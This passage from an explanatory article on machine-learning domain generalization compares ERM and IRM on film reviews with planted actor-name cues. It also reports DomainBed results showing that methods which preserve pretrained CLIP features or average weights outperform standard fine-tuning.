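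Grunenwald and colleagues also tried a milder case, in which they inserted two actors' names into 5% of film reviews, one usually in positive reviews and the other usually in negative ones. The target combined unchanged reviews with reviews containing helpful or misleading names. ERM scored 75.5% on the source and 73.9% on the target, while IRM with λ = 100 scored 73.3% and 70.4%. Choosing between these two models by source accuracy therefore selects the one that is better on average on the target, although IRM was almost 10 points more accurate on the reviews with misleading names. IRM with a weaker penalty, λ = 10, scored 74.5% on the target, slightly above ERM.

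### Methods that preserve pretrained features

More recent methods have moved well ahead of ERM on the DomainBed datasets, though mostly by a different route from IRM. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, started every method from the same pretrained CLIP-style model. They report average target accuracy over five DomainBed datasets, without the two digit datasets:

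| Method | Approach | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | Matches features across domains | 65.0 |
| ERM | Standard fine-tuning | 65.5 |
| Zero-shot model | No fine-tuning | 71.5 |
| SWAD | Averages the weights over part of training | 72.2 |
| MPA | Averages the weights after an initial period | 73.6 |
| MIRO | Keeps the features close to the pretrained ones | 75.0 |
| CLIPood | Keeps both weights and outputs close to the pretrained model | 78.1 |

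ERM scores 12.6 points below CLIPood and 6 points below the model without fine-tuning, so standard fine-tuning destroys useful features here. CORAL, the best method in DomainBed, is no better than ERM. The gains come from keeping what the model learned in pretraining or from averaging its weights, rather than from matching the source domains to each other.

These results don't show whether source validation would have hidden the gains, because Teterwak and colleagues used the hyperparameters that each method's creators recommended instead of running a new search and selecting by source accuracy. Using recommended hyperparameters avoids source validation's bias towards ERM, but the creators may have chosen them using results on these same benchmarks.

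SWAD and MPA both average weights, but SWAD uses the loss on source validation data to choose which part of training to average over, while MPA starts after a set number of steps. Teterwak and colleagues split the target images by how closely the pretrained model had matched each one to its correct label. On the poorly matched images, MPA scored 53.0% and SWAD 51.1%, and they attribute the difference to SWAD overfitting to the source domains. MPA also led on the well-matched images, by 79.8% to 78.6%, so at most 0.7 points of its 1.9-point lead on the poorly matched images is specific to them.
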